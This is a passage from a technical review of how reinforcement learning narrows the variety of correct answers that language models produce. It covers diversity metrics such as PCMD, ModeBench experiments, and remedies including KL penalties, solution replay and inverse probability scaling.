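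The reward term therefore pushes the policy toward narrow outputs, and the KL penalty counteracts this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the penalty is needed only to keep it near the reference.

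When all correct answers earn the same reward, the reward term exerts no such pressure among them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers is equally good. With a KL penalty of any strength, the optimal policy keeps the reference's nine-to-one ratio, so it does not collapse completely onto B. "Designed to mode collapse" is too strong for this case, since the optimum is no narrower among correct answers than the reference.

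The optimum can even be more varied than the reference. In the mathematics problem, the reference gives the wrong answer A 90% of the time and has an entropy of 0.36 nats. At β = 1, the optimum moves some of that probability to B and C, which raises the entropy to 0.62 nats. At β = 0.1, most of the probability is on B and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

Preference training with a small β narrows outputs much more easily, because raters seldom split exactly evenly. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, two answers that are equally likely under the reference stay within a factor of ten of each other in probability only if the reward model predicts that raters would split no more unevenly than 51.2% to 48.8%.

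## Diversity loss measured in training

When a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among those answers, but trained models usually don't. The size of the measured loss in diversity depends on what counts as a different answer.

The measures that need the least compute compare wording, for example by counting distinct word sequences, but they count a paraphrase as something new. Others use a second model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which takes more compute and makes the result depend on that model. For some problems, a program can identify the solution in each correct answer and check whether the solutions differ. These measures can give conflicting results. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, ordinary training made the word sequences more varied and the meanings less varied.

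### Separating variety from accuracy

Counting distinct correct solutions seems the obvious approach, but the count rises when a model simply becomes more accurate. If P is the chance that a response is correct and q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c, the expected number of distinct correct solutions in K samples is

Σ_c [1 − (1 − P · q_c)^K]

This grows with P even if the shares stay the same. To remove the effect of accuracy, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

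PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

PCMD is the chance that two randomly chosen correct responses use different solutions. In the running mathematics problem, where B and C are the correct answers, PCMD is 0 if every correct response gives the same answer and 0.5 if B and C are equally common.

| Policy | Probability of B | Probability of C | Distinct correct answers in 8 samples | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9% | 1% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
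| Exact optimum at β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| A narrowed policy | 99% | 1% | 1.08 | 0.02 |

The narrowed policy almost always answers B, but its eight samples contain more distinct correct answers than the reference policy's do, because the reference policy is usually wrong.

PCMD requires at least two correct responses to a problem, so a model's averages before and after training may cover different problems.

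### From preference training to checked solutions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of SFT and RLHF models. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs were less varied on several measures. Because a reward model scores some answers above others, the exact optimum may itself be narrow, so the result doesn't show whether training missed its target.

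Problems with several equally rewarded solutions give a cleaner test of diversity loss. D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of five tasks of this kind, in which a program checks each answer and identifies the solution it uses.

| Task | What the model writes | What makes two solutions different | Average number of known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | Colors for the blank points of a network | Any point has a different color | 6.3 |
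| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a given number | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | A function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | The factors it returns | 229 |
| MathIR | Steps that solve an equation | The intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets dietary limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

They trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 384 problems per task and tested them on 128 others. Training used GRPO, Dr. GRPO or MaxRL, a related algorithm that gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. The largest drop was in Python, where the model could solve 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

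The smallest model lost the most diversity. Across the five tasks, GRPO and Dr. GRPO removed 98% to 99% of the correct solutions it had produced beyond the first in eight samples, compared with 42% to 72% for the two larger models. In Python, the smallest model's eight responses to a problem almost always differed in text before training. During Dr. GRPO training, its eight responses to each problem became identical, and many of these repeated answers were wrong.

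Sampling at a higher temperature after training didn't recover the lost solutions. The smallest model's PCMD after Dr. GRPO stayed at or below 0.021 at every temperature tested up to 2, on every task where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure it.

The size of such effects depends on which solutions count as different. In Python, returning 3 as a factor of 18 counts as different from returning 6, though dividing 18 by either number gives the other. Counting each such pair as one solution shrank or eliminated some of the differences between training methods in Python.

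### Frontier models on the same problems

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models from 2026 without training them. Averaged over the tasks and difficulty levels where all seven could be compared, the models' PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 equally common solutions.

Taking more samples helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 32 Python problems 512 times at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, it found an average of 1.3 of about 355 solutions per problem. In a separate test on graph coloring at that level, all 1,024 of its answers were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same coloring.

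These figures show that the models' answers are concentrated, but not that reinforcement learning concentrated them, since there was no earlier version of each model to compare. The wording of the request also affects diversity. Removing hints about how to solve the MathIR problems led GPT-5.6 Sol to produce almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers.

Different models often converged on different solutions. On average, four responses from each of two models contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions than eight responses from one of them. A user who needs alternatives may therefore get more of them by asking a second model than by asking the first one again.

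### How a small early lead grows

In ModeBench, every correct solution earns the same reward, so the preference for one over another comes from sampling, not from the reward. Suppose a policy gives correct solution B with probability 9% and correct solution C with probability 1%, and training draws 16 responses. On average, the group contains 1.44 copies of B and 0.16 copies of C. Each copy is reinforced equally, so B receives nine times as much reinforcement in total and appears even more often in the next group.

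*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the speed of this process for a policy in which each outcome has its own adjustable score. With no penalty and a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the formula reduces to

rate of change of ln(p_B/p_C) = (1 − P) · (p_B − p_C)

The first factor is the policy's error rate, and the second is B's lead over C. This process produced the earlier result, in which B was about 240 times as likely as C when accuracy reached 99%. If training continued to 99.99% accuracy, the ratio would be about 2,400. B's lead keeps growing, but more slowly as the error rate falls.

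*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports a small simulation in which GRPO lost diversity even though all the correct outputs started with equal probabilities. Random sampling drew one of them a few more times than the others, training amplified the difference, and the policy settled on one correct output by chance.

A solution can also start with a higher probability because there are more ways to reach it. In a grid experiment in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse*, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the first, despite an entropy bonus. In a language model, a proof method that can be worded in many ways could gain a similar advantage.

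The paper claims that this collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty, but its proof covers only the expected reward. A penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference's nine-to-one ratio, though the pull can be weak. When accuracy is 99% and B is 240 times as likely as C, the exact reward gradient pushes their odds apart about 100 times as strongly as a penalty with β = 0.001 pulls them back. At β = 0.1, the two would be about equal.

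As accuracy approaches 100%, the push fades, so unlimited training with exact gradients could in principle restore the nine-to-one ratio. But a real run estimates gradients from samples, and at this point only about 6% of groups of 16 contain C. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* cites Gai and colleagues (2025), who found the same kind of amplification in RLVR with a KL penalty.

### Narrowing after every answer is correct

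A policy's outputs can keep getting less varied after it has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small transformer that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. They first trained it on example routes, then rewarded it for producing any valid route between two given points.

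Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. But during training, the number of distinct routes it produced in 100 attempts at the same pair fell to one. As this variety disappeared, further training also reduced its accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen.

The cause at this stage is random drift. The basic algorithm in this study makes each valid route it samples slightly more likely, even when all routes are valid. These updates cancel out on average, but their random effects accumulate, and Wang and colleagues prove that the expected distance from an even spread over the valid steps never shrinks. GRPO and Dr. GRPO shouldn't drift this way, because they compare responses within a group and make no update when all are correct, so they must lose diversity mostly while the policy still makes mistakes.

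### Practising solutions that sampling has stopped finding

One way to break the feedback loop is to store each solution the first time it appears. D'Aliberti and colleagues keep one correct example of every solution found for a training problem, up to 16, and regularly train the policy to reproduce all of them with equal weight, however often each was found. They call the method Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO and Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL.

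The table shows averages over the five tasks for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Problems solved within 8 attempts | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44% | 0.004 |
| Dr. GRPO, 50% longer | 43% | 0.013 |
| Dr. GRPO, 24 responses per group instead of 16 | 44% | 0.008 |
| Replay of only the first solution found | 71% | 0.22 |
| Replay of every stored solution | 75–80% | 0.37 |

More training and larger groups made almost no difference, whereas replay improved both accuracy and variety. Most of the gain in accuracy, and more than half of the gain in variety, came from replaying a single stored success. One reason is that Dr. GRPO's groups often produced no update. In Python, only 1.5% of them contained both right and wrong answers, which an update requires. The stored examples still provided a training signal.

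The extra solutions helped when a problem changed. The researchers removed an option, such as an ingredient or a color, and checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. Re:Dr raised the chance of having a working answer by 20 percentage points in graph coloring and 10 in PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 in MathIR, where even the replay-trained model nearly always used one solution.

Replay can preserve only solutions the policy has already found, and it needs a program that detects when two solutions differ. On ordinary mathematics problems, where the checker compares only final answers, replay stores one success per problem. It still recovered much of what Dr. GRPO had lost on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The starting model solved 87.5% of them within 32 attempts, the Dr. GRPO model 76.7% and the Re:Dr model 85.0%.

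There is less evidence for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, with one run per task, Re:Max clearly beat MaxRL on three of the four tasks tested and performed about the same on PantryPlan.

### Varying the penalty strength

d'Aliberti and colleagues also added a KL penalty to Dr. GRPO and tried six values of β between 0.001 and 0.3 on the smallest model, with the untrained model as the reference. The results at the strongest setting differed greatly between tasks.

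| Task | Method | PCMD | Problems solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

In PantryPlan the penalty did better on both measures. The untrained model already chose many different sets of ingredients, with a PCMD of about 0.91. The exact optimum under a KL penalty would leave the PCMD unchanged on each problem, and the trained model came close, at 0.931.

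In MathIR the same penalty left the model unable to solve most problems. The formula for the target distribution offers a possible explanation. At β = 0.3, a one-point reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal policy solves it 2.7% of the time, which gives about a 20% chance of success within eight attempts. This is only an illustration, since the actual starting rates vary between problems.

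In graph coloring, replay gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than any β tested. On average over the three tasks where the untrained model's PCMD could be measured, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety also lowered accuracy.

The planning study describes the same trade-off one step at a time. With a penalty strength λ, Wang and colleagues prove that when training settles, the probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to

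(probability under the base model) × exp(chance of completing a valid route / λ)

Suppose every valid step leads to a complete route and λ = 1. If the base model chooses valid steps 90% of the time, the penalized policy chooses them 96% of the time. If the base model chooses them only 10% of the time, the penalized policy does so only 23% of the time. The penalty therefore preserves variety with little loss of accuracy when the base model is capable, but it keeps accuracy low when the base model is weak.

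In the experiments, a larger λ preserved more distinct routes and lowered training accuracy, as the formula predicts. But every run started from the same base model, so the experiments did not directly test the contrast the theory predicts between capable and weak models. The difference between PantryPlan and MathIR fits that prediction, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

The "either zero" case also matters because a step whose probability has fallen to zero can stay there under the penalty, even if the base model took it often. The penalty therefore has to act before the policy stops sampling the solution.

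### Rewarding rare outcomes more

Other remedies change which distribution the policy should learn. Soft Preference Learning and MARA, described earlier, weaken or cancel the reference's preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes inverse probability scaling, which counteracts the feedback loop by dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. If B appears eight times in a sampled group and C once, each copy of C gets eight times the reward of a copy of B, so both outcomes receive the same total.

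With exact probabilities, outcome i's score z_i changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i · Σ_k r_k

The change stops at the reward-proportional distribution, in which B and C each get 50% and the wrong answer A gets 0%.

The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model proposes explanations that fit some observations and a program has a full list of the valid ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a KL penalty with all three methods. The third method, FlowRL, trains the policy toward a distribution set by the rewards. The table shows the share of valid explanations that each trained model found.

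| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The KL penalty can't explain these large gains because all the methods had one. But the results don't include the untrained model, so they don't show how much variety GRPO removed, or whether the new method preserved existing variety or created more.

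The correction is only partial in practice, because a group of samples gives only a rough estimate of an outcome's probability. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups of 16 and gets no credit in the rest. Results also varied erratically with group size. At one setting, the share of causal diagrams found was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

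The method also did well in drug discovery, but the comparison is doubtful. On the task restricted to amide coupling, it found 1,478 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while the standard method, REINVENT, found about one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of this task, REINVENT found 5,433 within 10,000 evaluations. A gap that large suggests differences in set-up strongly affected REINVENT's results.

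Making probability proportional to reward suits tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. With graded rewards, it can put most of the probability on mediocre answers because there are so many of them. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have a reward of 0.1 each, the best answer gets about 1% of the probability.

### Matching a chosen distribution

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* aims to equalize probability only among correct answers. It keeps GRPO's total push toward the correct responses in a group but gives more of it to those with low probability under the policy. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the average share of mathematics problems solved within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. First-attempt accuracy fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. The correct solutions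 also had fewer equations in common. A general entropy bonus made the equations less varied than GRPO did, probably because it also rewards variety in wrong answers and in wording.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a distribution-matching term to GRPO. The method, DMPO, gives each response in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α works like a temperature. It then penalizes the squared difference between these targets and the shares the policy assigns.

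The policy's shares use the average log probability per token, so equal shares don't mean equal probabilities. If two answers of 100 and 200 tokens both average −0.5 nats per token, the shorter one is e⁵⁰ times as likely. The method therefore makes responses similarly predictable token by token, which is a looser goal than sampling them equally often.

The researchers tested it on optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid answers can differ in quality. They scored the quality of each answer relative to a solution from a conventional algorithm. The average score rose from 38.4% with GRPO to 43.1% on problems presented as images, and from 40.1% to 43.9% on text versions. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

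One would hope that wider exploration leads to better answers, but the study didn't count distinct solutions, so the better answers are only indirect evidence that the method preserved them. The matching term also did little by itself. Without GRPO's reward term, the score on image problems was 38.5%, about the same as with GRPO alone. At α = 1, the best possible response has a target share only about three times that of a complete failure, so GRPO has to supply most of the pressure toward good answers.

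In the planning study, Wang and colleagues also tried a larger change, replacing the policy gradient with Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the future reward of each step. When they rewarded reaching the destination and penalized each invalid move, all valid next steps got the same score, so the model kept choosing among them. It also found routes between unseen pairs of points more accurately than the policy gradient model did. When they rewarded only complete valid routes, the Q-learning model's accuracy fell to almost zero. The method therefore needs a program that can check individual steps, and checking them is easy on a map of known connections but much harder in a proof or an essay.
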